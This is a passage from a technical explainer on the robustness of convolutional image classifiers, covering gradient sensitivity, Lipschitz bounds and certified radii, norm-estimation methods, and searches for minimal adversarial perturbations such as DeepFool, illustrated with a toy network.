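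| First convolution after it | 2,200 | 0.39 | 1,275 | 0.33 |
| Second convolution | 3,147 | 0.50 | 1,601 | 0.50 |
| Third convolution | 6,283 | 0.50 | 3,064 | 0.52 |

Within each network, the layer with the smallest singular value gave the most effective perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that a larger singular value does not always mean a higher fooling rate, but they see a rough correspondence when comparing networks, and say that VGG-19 generally has larger values than VGG-16. In these four layers, however, VGG-16 has the larger values.

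One reason to distrust the comparison is that the singular value depends on the scale of the hidden layer's output. Multiplying that output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes the singular value ten times larger but leaves the network's answers unchanged. The method is therefore better at finding damaging perturbations than at ranking networks. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) develops it further for finding such perturbations.

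### A sensitivity score for each image

*Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016) uses the gradient to find individual images with unstable outputs. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the score for one network output is s² times the squared length of that output's gradient. Computing it takes one backward pass.

Gradients give similar scores for other changes. For small random shifts of the image, the score combines the network's gradient with the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, so strong edges in sensitive places raise it. For pepper noise, which turns each pixel black with probability p, the score is p²(Σvi)² + p(1 − p)Σvi², where vi is the value of pixel i multiplied by the network's derivative with respect to that pixel.

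The scores were tested on AlexNet with a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. For each test image, the score was compared with the standard deviation of the output across ten perturbed copies. The correlation was high for small perturbations but lower when the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise was 4 instead of 1 on the 0–255 scale, and when pepper noise affected 1% of pixels instead of 0.1%.

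A standard deviation of 4 is 0.016 on the 0–1 scale, so the approximation weakened at noise levels far below the 0.1 used for the toy network. Rodner and colleagues attribute this to both the linear approximation and the small number of copies. A standard deviation estimated from ten copies is typically off by nearly a quarter, but this was equally true for the weaker noise, so the linear approximation is the more likely cause of the decline.

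The most sensitive images tended to show low-contrast birds, while the least sensitive ones often had distinctive colour patterns. Surprisingly, AlexNet classified the sensitive images with high confidence before noise was added, so a user who relied on that confidence would not have noticed that they were sensitive.

### When the approximation breaks down

The linear formula stops being exact once a ReLU switches. In the toy network, the shortest change that does this brings y1 from 1 to 0 and has an L2 norm of 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. As the noise gets stronger, the prediction gets steadily worse:

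| Noise level | Predicted root mean square change in the margin | True value | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.574 | 0.574 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.149 | 1.139 | 1% too high |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 2.48 | 16% too high |
| 1 | 5.74 | 4.24 | 35% too high |

The predictions are too high because both units start active and can only switch off. An inactive unit causes the opposite error. A ReLU with a pre-activation of −0.01 has a derivative of zero, so the gradient predicts no response. But under noise that gives the pre-activation a standard deviation of 0.224, the ReLU's output changes by about 0.15 (root mean square). A real CNN has so many units that some are bound to have pre-activations close to zero on any image, so the region where the formula is exact can be tiny.

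Lowering the density of pepper noise doesn't make it a small perturbation, because each affected pixel still changes all the way to black. In the toy network, blackening the first, second or third pixel alone changes the margin by −2, 3.5 or −0.5, but the gradient predicts −4, 4 and −0.5. At low densities the predicted mean squared change is therefore about twice the true one, and this ratio doesn't improve as the density falls further. In a photograph, a single pixel usually has much less influence on any unit, so the error should be smaller.

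Saturated outputs cause a larger error. With two classes, the gradient of the correct class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the margin's gradient. In the toy network, the probability gradient has length 1.35. Multiplying the last layer by ten raises p from 0.62 to 0.993 and reduces that length to 0.38. At noise level 0.1, the gradient then predicts a root mean square change in probability of 0.038, but the actual change is about 0.39. The prediction is too low because it uses only the slope at the clean image, and the noise often moves the margin out of the flat part of the softmax curve.

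We can detect all of these problems by drawing a few hundred noise vectors δ at the intended level and comparing the actual change z(x + δ) − z(x) with the predicted change Jδ for each one. Using the same δ for both removes most of the sampling error. In the toy network at level 0.2, the two changes differ in only about 13 of 1,000 copies, those in which a ReLU switches off. Comparing two averages would miss this difference, because the simulated root mean square change from 1,000 copies is uncertain by about 2%.

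If the differences are large, the comparison can be repeated with half the noise. If they persist at very small noise, the code probably contains an error. If the noise is too small, however, rounding error can hide the change in the logits, because the usual number format keeps only about seven significant digits.

*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares sensitivity estimates from random projections with estimates from actual small changes, in networks that predict the consequences of actions. Both estimates showed lower sensitivity after training with noise in every task. According to the paper, this holds only near the tested inputs.

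### Jacobian norms and generalisation

The finding mentioned earlier, that networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tend to generalise better, comes from *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. Novak and colleagues trained more than 300,000 networks with randomly chosen settings and mostly compared those that classified every training image correctly, to avoid confusing poor generalisation with failure to learn the training data.

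The study used only fully connected networks, so it is not direct evidence about CNNs. It also used the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, which predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the logits. With the softmax Jacobian, however, some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, because the softmax saturates when the network is confident, even if its prediction is wrong.

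Novak and colleagues also counted how often ReLUs switched along a path through the input space. Both the count and the Jacobian norm were lower near training images than far from them, so the linear approximation may work better on ordinary images than on random inputs. The count was a poor way to compare networks of different sizes, since larger networks have more units that can switch.

*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits during training was somewhat more effective than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities. This is likely because a network can shrink the Jacobian of the probabilities just by scaling up its logits, as the toy network did.

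Experiments with CNNs give a more mixed picture. Hoffman and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 76.8% | 115 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | 80.7% | 184 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian norm | 75.4% | 4 |

The most accurate of the three networks has the largest norm, though part of the difference may come from the scale of its logits. The penalty made the network more resistant to random noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but brought no visible improvement on ImageNet.

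Recent work also weakens the rule that a smaller norm is better. Tsyganov and colleagues penalised several norms while training a CNN on CIFAR-100. Under a two-step gradient attack, accuracy was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with a Frobenius penalty, and 14.5% with a penalty on the largest response to any single pixel value. The gains are small, and a two-step attack is too weak to show how robust the networks are.

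Walker and colleagues give a reason not to push the Jacobian's norm to zero. At any image x, a ReLU network's logits equal J(x)·x, where J(x) is the Jacobian, plus an offset from the biases. Ordinary training keeps the offset small, so most of the margin has to come from the Jacobian term. Accuracy collapsed when they penalised the Jacobian heavily enough to bring it to zero.

They argue that the gradient's direction matters as well. When the training images are too sparse to reveal any structure connecting them, they prove that the best classifier under a limit on the combined size of the Jacobian and the offset has a Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of the image. The toy network has no biases, so its margin of 0.5 is exactly the dot product of its gradient and the image, (4, −4, 1)·(1, 1, 0.5). A gradient pointing along the image would produce the same margin with a length of 0.33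 instead of 5.745. Most of the toy network's sensitivity therefore contributes nothing to its margin at this image.

*Neural Expansion* (2026), which presents a theory of why deep networks generalise, uses the largest singular value of the last hidden layer's Jacobian instead of a sum over all the singular values. It proves that the length of the training loss gradient is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the final weights times this singular value. In the toy network, the bound is 7.5 and the actual length is 2.2. The bound leaves out a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it is especially loose for images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

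### A measure that does not depend on scale

Like the size of a perturbation, the Jacobian norm depends on the pixel scale. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, propose an influence measure that avoids this. It compares how much a tiny perturbation changes a chosen quantity, such as the loss, with how much it changes the predicted probabilities. They measure the change in the probabilities with Fisher information, a standard gauge of how easy it is to tell two nearby distributions apart. The influence is the largest ratio, over all perturbation directions, of the squared change in the chosen quantity to the squared change in the probabilities. Rescaling the perturbation multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

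This makes it possible to compare perturbations that share no natural unit, such as changes to the weights of different layers. Shu and Zhu also used the measure to detect outliers among training images, which they made by overlaying two MNIST digits. Its ROC curve was almost the same as the Jacobian norm's, but it did clearly better on precision and recall, which are more informative when outliers are rare.

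For noise on pixels, however, the invariance removes the sensitivity that an analyst wants to measure. In a two-class network, a small change Δf in the margin alters the loss by (1 − p)·Δf, and the corresponding Fisher information is p(1 − p)·(Δf)². Dividing the square of the loss change by the Fisher information gives (1 − p)/p, which does not depend on the gradient. The toy network scores 0.61 at the usual image, and it would score the same if its margin were ten times as sensitive to every pixel. The formula also holds for more than two classes, provided that changes to the image can shift the probabilities in every direction. The measure then ranks images only by the probability of the correct class, which helps to find mislabelled or ambiguous images but cannot predict how far noise will move the output.

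## Bounding the largest possible output change

The Jacobian at an image predicts the effect of very small changes, but the network may be steeper a short distance away. To rule out every harmful perturbation up to a given size, an analyst needs a number that holds over a whole region. The Lipschitz constant is such a number. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin f, a perturbation δ can lower the margin by at most K·‖δ‖. The classification is therefore safe from every perturbation shorter than

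f(x) / K

Researchers call this the certified radius. Norms below are L2 norms unless stated otherwise.

Over a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), K equals the maximum length of the gradient of f there, as Luo and colleagues explain. In the toy network, the gradient takes four values, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Its length is 5.745 when both are active, 4.472 when only the first is, 2.236 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The true constant is therefore 5.745, and the certified radius at the usual image is 0.5/5.745 = 0.0870. This is also the exact distance to the nearest misclassification, because both ReLUs stay active within that distance of the image.

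### When the network has several logits

Software often computes a Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of logits instead of the margin. If that vector moves by a distance d, one logit can rise by d/√2 while another falls by d/√2, so the gap between them can shrink by as much as √2·d. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2·L.

The factor √2 is always valid but can make the radius smaller than necessary. The toy network's logits have a true constant of 4.583, which gives a radius of 0.5/(1.414 × 4.583) = 0.0771, about 11% too small. The formula is exact only if the perturbation that changes the logits most also moves the two of them equally in opposite directions, which is not the case for this network.

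Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) avoid the factor by treating each rival class as a separate two-class problem. For each rival, they bound the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, then divide the gap between the two logits by that bound to get a radius. The certified radius is the smallest of these.

An L2 radius also implies a much smaller L-infinity radius. If no entry of a perturbation exceeds ε in absolute value, its L2 norm can be as large as ε·√n for an image with n values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is about 388.

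### Multiplying the layers

The usual way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is to bound each layer's constant and multiply the bounds. If the first layer stretches a change by a factor of at most K1 and the second by at most K2, together they stretch it by at most K1·K2. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm. ReLU has constant 1, since it never moves two values further apart.

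In the toy network, the first layer has spectral norm √7 ≈ 2.646, and the last layer, which computes the margin, has spectral norm √5 ≈ 2.236. Their product is 5.916, slightly above the true constant of 5.745. The guaranteed radius is 0.5/5.916 = 0.0845, which is 3% less than the true distance.

The product would be exact only if the first layer's most stretched output pointed in the direction to which the last layer responds most. Here the two directions are (1, −1) and (2, −1), about 18 degrees apart, so the product is only slightly too large. Deeper networks have many pairs of adjacent layers, and the overestimates from these pairs multiply.

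Real CNNs contain other kinds of layer, for which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, collect the rules:

- A skip connection adds constants. If a block outputs x + g(x) and g has constant K, the block has a constant of at most 1 + K.
- For max pooling, they use the largest number of pooling windows that contain the same pixel. With 3 × 3 windows moving two pixels at a time, this is 4. The square root, 2, is already enough, because the L2 norm adds up squared changes and each one counts at most four times.
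- Batch normalisation, which rescales every channel, has a constant equal to its largest scaling factor. Delattre and colleagues remark that people rarely include it. Without it, the product is not a bound for the network as a whole.

### The norm of a convolution, from below

A convolution's matrix is usually too large to store, but power iteration works without it. The procedure is the same as for the Jacobian, except that it alternates between the convolution and the transposed convolution, which multiplies each output value by the same filter weights and sends the results back to the pixels that value came from.

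For the toy network's first layer, the transposed convolution turns the pair (u1, u2) into the vector (2·u1, −u1 + 2·u2, −u2), whose length is the current estimate. Applying the convolution to this vector and rescaling the result to length 1 gives the next u.

From u = (1, 0), the first result is (2, −1, 0), with length 2.236. The next estimates are 2.526, 2.621 and 2.641, rising towards the true value of 2.646.

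Every estimate is too low, so stopping early gives no safe bound. With 2.236 in place of the first layer's norm, the product for the network is 5 and the "guaranteed" radius is 0.1, but a perturbation of length 0.0870 already eliminates the margin. The estimate also depends on the starting vector. From u = (1, 1), it stays at 1.732 in every round because this vector has no component in the most stretched direction. A random starting vector almost never lacks that component entirely, but the component can be small enough to slow convergence.

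### Gram iteration, from above

Delattre and colleagues proposed a method that approaches the norm from the other side. It starts from the matrix G and repeatedly replaces it with GᵀG, which squares all the singular values. The largest one soon dwarfs the rest, so the Frobenius norm, which combines them all, is almost entirely due to it. Undoing the squarings with a root gives the estimate. If the singular values are σ1, σ2 and so on, the estimate at step t is

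(σ1^p + σ2^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^t.

All the terms are positive, so this is never below σ1. The toy layer has singular values √7 and √3:

| Step | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 2 | 2.526 | 2.760 |
| 3 | 2.621 | 2.657 |
| 4 | 2.641 | 2.646 |

An analyst can stop Gram iteration at any step and still have a valid bound. Even the first value, 3.162, gives a radius of 0.0707, which is smaller than necessary but safe.

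On 100 random matrices of 2,000 × 1,000, power iteration's estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100, and some runs needed about 5,000 rounds to converge fully. Gram iteration's estimate was too high by less than one part in 100,000 after 10 steps. This took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for 100 rounds of power iteration. However, Gram iteration has to hold the matrix in memory. Its numbers also grow so fast that the program must rescale the matrix at every step and reverse the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer a bound.

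### The Fourier method

A convolution's structure solves the memory problem. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) studies convolutions that wrap around, so that a filter reaching past the right edge of the image takes its pixels from the left edge. With one input and one output channel, such a convolution multiplies a wave of any frequency by a number and leaves the frequency unchanged. These numbers are the entries of the filter's Fourier transform, and their absolute values are the layer's singular values.

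For a layer with m input and m output channels on an n × n grid, each frequency has an m × m matrix instead of a single number. The layer's singular values are those of all n² matrices taken together. Computing them this way takes two lines of code and on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, while decomposing the layer's full matrix takes about n⁶m³. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the first method needs roughly a million times fewer operations.

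An older shortcut was to rearrange the filter weights into a small matrix and use its norm as the layer's norm. Sedghi and colleagues warn that the two are often quite different. For the toy layer, the small matrix's norm is the length of the filter (2, −1), or 2.236, which is too low. Multiplying it by √2 gives a valid upper bound, because each pixel appears in at most two filter positions, but the result, 3.162, is loose.

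Delattre and colleagues combine the two ideas by running Gram iteration on the small matrix at each frequency. For all the convolutions of ResNet18, a widely used CNN with 18 layers, this took 0.04 seconds, while the full Fourier decomposition took 185 seconds. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) presents another scalable method, local Fourier analysis, which computes every singular value and not just the largest.

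### Padding and stride

Most CNNs pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the Fourier result is an approximation and can be too low. For example, suppose the toy layer had a third output. With wrap-around, that output would be 2·x3 − x1 and the layer's norm would be 2.646, the same as without padding. With zero padding, it would be 2·x3 and the norm would be 2.762.

The same thing happens in trained networks, though the difference is usually small. For one 128-channel layer of ResNet18, the Fourier method and Gram iteration both give 4.39, but power iteration with zero padding gives 4.41. Power iteration cannot overestimate the true value, so 4.39 is not a valid upper bound for the layer with the zero padding the network uses.

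Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, correct the wrap-around bound from step t by multiplying it by (1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), where α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/n for a k × k filter on an n × n image. For a 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 image at step 3, the factor is 1.037. The paper also gives a version of Gram iteration that works with zero padding directly, by convolving the filter with itself instead of squaring a matrix. In its tests on random filters, the estimate from power iteration could still be well below the true norm after 100 rounds.

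A layer with a stride of two computes a subset of the outputs it would compute with a stride of one, so its norm cannot be larger. If the toy layer kept only its first output, its norm would drop from 2.646 to 2.236. The stride-one value is therefore still a valid bound, though a loose one. In *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) extend the Fourier method to give exact values for a stride of s, provided that s divides the image width. They split the filter into s² interleaved parts and treat them as extra input channels. To reduce computation, they also compress each layer so that all its nonzero singular values belong to a convolution with fewer channels.

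### How loose the product becomes

Random matrices give an idea of how fast the product of layer norms can drift from the truth. Take a network of very wide linear layers with independent random weights, scaled so that each layer has spectral norm 2. A standard result in random matrix theory gives the norm of the whole network:

| Layers | True norm | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
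| 5 | 3.9 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1,048,576 |

For trained CNNs, nobody knows exactly how far the product is from the true constant, because direct methods for computing the constant do not scale to networks this deep. But the product is too large to be useful. Delattre and colleagues list the norms of ResNet18's 20 convolutions after training on ImageNet, which range from 1.21 to 17.60. Combining them with the rule for skip connections gives about 3 × 10¹⁴. This leaves out batch normalisation, which could raise or lower the figure. Even if batch normalisation lowered it by a factor of a million, a margin of 10 would guarantee a radius of only about 0.00000002, while the smallest possible change to a single 8-bit number is 0.004.

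Small errors in the layer norms also multiply. Delattre and colleagues compared the network bounds from several methods with the one from 100 rounds of power iteration:

| Network | Gram iteration | Best of four rearranged filters | Closed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 times | 24 times | 5 × 10⁹ times |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 times | 88 times | 3 × 10¹⁰ times |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 times | 84,000 times | 3 × 10⁹⁶ times |

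For individual layers of ResNet18, the rearranged-filter method estimates the norm to within a factor of two. The product of the layer norms is useful only if each norm is accurate, but even accurate norms do not account for misalignment between layers.

### Tighter bounds

Semidefinite programming reduces the loss by treating the layers together. Let Δy be the change in a unit's pre-activation and Δr the change in its output. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so Δr lies between 0 and Δy, and Δr·(Δy − Δr) is never negative. The best-known method, LipSDP, looks for a non-negative weight λ for every unit and the smallest K such that

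(Δf)² + 2·Σ λ·Δr·(Δy − Δr) ≤ K²·‖δ‖²

for all values of δ and Δr. The sum is never negative when Δr comes from a real ReLU, so the inequality guarantees that |Δf| ≤ K·‖δ‖. Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and standard solvers exist for it. In the toy network, the weights 5.5 and 3.67 prove K = 5.745, so the method recovers the true constant exactly.

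LipSDP is hard to apply to large networks because its matrix for a single layer is as large as the covariance matrix in moment propagation, which is already impractical for networks that process photographs. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that LipSDP's matrix condition also grows with the depth of the network. A newer method, ECLipsE, goes through the network one layer at a time and stores only a fixed number of matrices, so its memory use depends on the width of each layer but not on the network's depth.

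ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, use semidefinite constraints during training. They replace the single large condition with one per layer and enforce each only on randomly chosen low-dimensional subspaces. They report tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with competitive accuracy and much better Lipschitz bounds. In general, a matrix condition that holds on a subspace can fail outside it, so anyone who needs a guarantee should compute a bound for the finished network separately.

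An exact calculation must find the steepest gradient among all the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that inputs can produce. The toy network has four such combinations, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Exact methods try to avoid checking every combination. Some represent the state of each ReLU with a binary variable and use an integer-programming solver. Others use branch and bound, which fixes one ReLU at a time and discards any group of combinations whose upper bound on the gradient is below a value already found. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) still describes these algorithms as taking exponential time, and semidefinite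 programming as a leading efficient alternative.

Restricting the region also helps. Within a small ball around one image, many ReLUs cannot switch, and a calculation can treat them as fixed. At the image (0.2, 0.2, 1), the toy network's pre-activations are 0.2 and −0.6, and its margin is 0.4. The second unit stays off for every perturbation shorter than 0.268, so within that distance the constant is at most 4.472 instead of 5.745. The certified radius rises from 0.070 to 0.089. A local constant applies only inside its ball, so the radius it certifies can never be larger than the ball's. Each image also needs its own calculation, whereas a global constant works for all of them. (Other verification methods bound the margin directly, and the next section covers them.)

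### Estimating the constant from sampled gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took a statistical route that works on large networks. Their score, CLEVER, estimates a local constant in four steps:

1. Draw many batches of random points from a ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and keep the greatest length in each batch.
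3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maxima of a quantity with an upper limit, to these values.
4. Take the fitted upper limit as the constant and divide the margin by it.

If the result is larger than the ball's radius, the score is that radius. The extrapolation in the third step distinguishes CLEVER from taking the steepest gradient found. The extrapolation is only approximate for a ReLU network, because the fitted curve is continuous but the network's gradient takes a finite number of values.

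Goodfellow (2018) objected, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a network, and the estimate can be too high. Attacks can also overestimate the size needed, because they can miss the smallest perturbation that works. They often miss it because of gradient masking, where a network has tiny or useless gradients but is still easy to fool. Gradient masking can make CLEVER overestimate too, so neither method guarantees that smaller perturbations will fail.

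This can happen, for example, if the toy network first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. Its output then changes only in steps, and the gradient is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER estimates a constant of zero and returns the largest radius it can. But lowering the first pixel and raising the second, each by slightly more than 0.05, shifts both rounded values by 0.1 and changes the margin from 0.5 to −0.3. That perturbation has a length of about 0.071, so rounding has made the network easier to fool.

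The true Lipschitz constant of a staircase function is infinite, so the rounded network violates CLEVER's assumptions. A follow-up paper by the CLEVER team proposes replacing the derivative of the rounding step with that of a smooth approximation. This works if the analyst knows the step is there. CLEVER is therefore useful for comparing networks with well-behaved gradients, but a security claim needs a proven bound.

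### Networks built to have a small constant

Since the product is so loose for ordinary networks, many researchers design networks for which it is tight. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value, which makes the product 1. But the other singular values become smaller than 1, so the output may change far less than the bound allows. Orthogonal layers set every singular value to 1, so a change keeps its length whatever its direction, and misalignment between layers no longer matters. ReLU can shrink a change because it sets negative values to zero, so these networks often use activation functions that preserve the length of small changes, such as the absolute value.

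Hu and colleagues prove that a wrap-around convolution with one input and one output channel is orthogonal, meaning it preserves all lengths, only if its filter has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and alternates shifts with orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. BRONet, an earlier design from 2025, uses the Fourier transform to make its convolutions orthogonal across many channels.

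Researchers judge these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. *LiST* points out that it is a lower limit on the true accuracy under the worst perturbation of size ε, while accuracy under an actual attack is an upper limit. The results below are for ε = 36/255, or 0.141. They come from Hu and colleagues, except for the ordinary ResNet18, which Delattre and colleagues trained or used as a baseline:

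| Network | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: certified | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 93.3% | – | 69.8% | – |
| BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| Largest LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On CIFAR-10, constrained networks are now almost as accurate as ordinary ones, but the comparison favors the constrained networks. The largest LipNeXt has 512 million parameters, over 40 times as many as ResNet18, and both BRONet and LipNeXt were also trained on synthetic images. Without those images, BRONet reaches 81.6% accuracy and a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters reaches 85.0%. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters is still about 13 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet18.

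Certifying a larger radius lowers accuracy further. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for ε = 1 on ImageNet. It classifies 41.0% of images correctly and certifies 22.4%, up from 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier convolutional network. Designs also differ in how they trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, a 2022 network built from almost-orthogonal layers certifies 49.0% of images at ε = 108/255, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, but its ordinary accuracy is 13 percentage points lower.

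Better norm estimates recover a little of the lost accuracy. The almost-orthogonal method rescales each layer using a safe but crude bound, which often scales the layer down more than necessary. Delattre and colleagues (2024) replaced this bound with one from three steps of Gram iteration. In a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.4%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.141 rose from 62.8% to 63.5%.

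Some experiments have limited the norms of individual convolutions without losing accuracy, but they don't show that a network with a small overall constant would be as accurate. Sedghi and colleagues periodically reduced the large singular values of a residual network's convolutions, and its CIFAR-10 test error fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. Delattre and colleagues pushed the norm of every convolution in ResNet18 to about 1 during training, and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.3% to 93.5%. Both networks kept their skip connections and batch normalisation. Even when every convolution has a norm of 1, the skip connections allow each of ResNet18's eight blocks to double a change, for a total factor of 256, and batch normalisation can scale the channels up further.

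Rescaling the logits can set a network's Lipschitz constant to any positive value without reducing accuracy. It is harder to keep the margins large at the same time when each layer's Lipschitz constant must be tightly bounded.

The certified radii are also small in pixel terms. If a perturbation changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, a radius of 36/255 covers a change of only up to 0.65 of a step on the 0–255 scale. For a 224 × 224 photograph, even ε = 1 covers only up to 0.66 of a step.

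## Finding the smallest change that alters the classification

A Lipschitz constant guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size alters the classification, but for ordinary deep CNNs that size is far too small to be useful. Another approach is to look for the minimal perturbation, the smallest δ in a chosen norm for which f(x + δ) ≤ 0. Many definitions also require every pixel of x + δ to stay in the valid range, which can make the minimal perturbation larger. At the toy network's usual image, (1, 1, 0.5), the minimal perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.0870 but raises the second pixel above 1. Keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 increases the norm to 0.121. The other toy results below ignore this limit.

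Any perturbation that alters the classification gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, since a smaller one may exist. If a search finds no such perturbation, it gives no limit. The average distance found over a test set is also an upper limit, and a network can get a high average just because the search works badly on it.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built a fast search on the linear approximation. If the margin were exactly linear with gradient g, the nearest misclassified point would lie in the direction −g, at a distance of f/‖g‖₂. DeepFool goes there and checks:

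1. Compute the margin f and its gradient g at the current image.
2. Add −f·g/‖g‖₂² to the image, which would bring a linear margin to zero.
3. If the classification has not changed, repeat from the new image.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push it just past the boundary.

With more than two classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to each other class and moves the input towards the nearest one. For the L-infinity norm, it changes every pixel with a nonzero derivative by f/‖g‖₁ in the direction that lowers the margin f, where g is the margin's gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

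At the toy network's usual image, the gradient is (4, −4, 1). One step gives a perturbation of size 0.5/√33 = 0.0870 in the L2 norm and 0.5/9 = 0.0556 in the L-infinity norm, excluding the extra 2%. Both values are exact because neither ReLU changes state during the step.

The image (1, 0.4, 1) is harder. Here y1 = 1.6 and y2 = −0.2, so the second ReLU is off, the margin is 3.2 and the gradient is (4, −2, 0). DeepFool's step is (−0.64, 0.32, 0), with a length of 0.716. During this step y2 rises above zero and the second ReLU switches on, so the margin falls to −0.44 instead of 0. The classification has changed, so the search stops. But the shortest perturbation is (−0.412, 0.412, −0.103), with a length of 0.592. It lowers the margin partly through the second ReLU, which doesn't contribute to the gradient at the original image. The error is larger in the L-infinity norm, where DeepFool's perturbation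 measures 0.533 and the minimum is 0.378.

A little more computation fixes this. Bisecting the line between the original image and DeepFool's result finds the boundary at a distance of 0.634. The gradient at that point is (4, −4, 1), which gives a new estimate of the boundary. The nearest point on this estimate is exactly 0.592 from the original image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, though they believe its results are close. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for the one-step sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. This comparison favours DeepFool because the lengths are measured in the L2 norm, while the sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the L-infinity norm. The optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues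 is a fairer comparison. On a LeNet for MNIST, DeepFool's perturbations were 20% shorter than the optimiser's and took 110 milliseconds each to compute, instead of more than four seconds.

### Searching at a fixed radius

Projected gradient search looks for a perturbation of size ε or less that alters the classification. Each step moves the image a set distance in the direction that lowers the margin. If the total perturbation then exceeds ε, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest allowed one. For the L2 norm, it shortens the vector to length ε, and for the L-infinity norm, it clips each entry to between −ε and ε. Analysts often repeat the search from several random starting points.

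At (1, 0.4, 1), with an L2 radius and step length of 0.6, the margin goes from 3.2 to 0.180, then 0.010, then −0.032. The third step changes the classification with a perturbation of L2 norm at most 0.6, well below DeepFool's 0.716, because the later steps use the gradient with both ReLUs on.

Repeating the search at different radii gives an estimate of the minimal perturbation. Minimum-norm searches adjust the radius as they run. DDN, for example, shrinks the radius slightly whenever the current image is misclassified and enlarges it otherwise, which keeps the search close to the boundary. It returns the shortest successful perturbation it found.

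### Which searches come closest

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of such searches on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each run could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. For methods that need a fixed radius, they added a search for the smallest radius that worked.

Their score compares curves of accuracy against perturbation size. A score of 100 means that an implementation matched, on every image, the smallest perturbation found by any of those tested. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

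| Search | Norm | Score | Passes | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | L2 | 92.9 | 1,996 | 278 s |
| APGD | L2 | 92.9 | 1,530 | 709 s |
| DeepFool (Foolbox library) | L2 | 40.6 | 511 | 21 s |
| APGD | L-infinity | 97.5 | 1,530 | 712 s |
| PDPGD | L-infinity | 90.8 | 1,984 | 285 s |
| One-step sign method | L-infinity | 62.9 | 60 | 8 s |
| DeepFool (Foolbox library) | L-infinity | 46.8 | 257 | 64 s |

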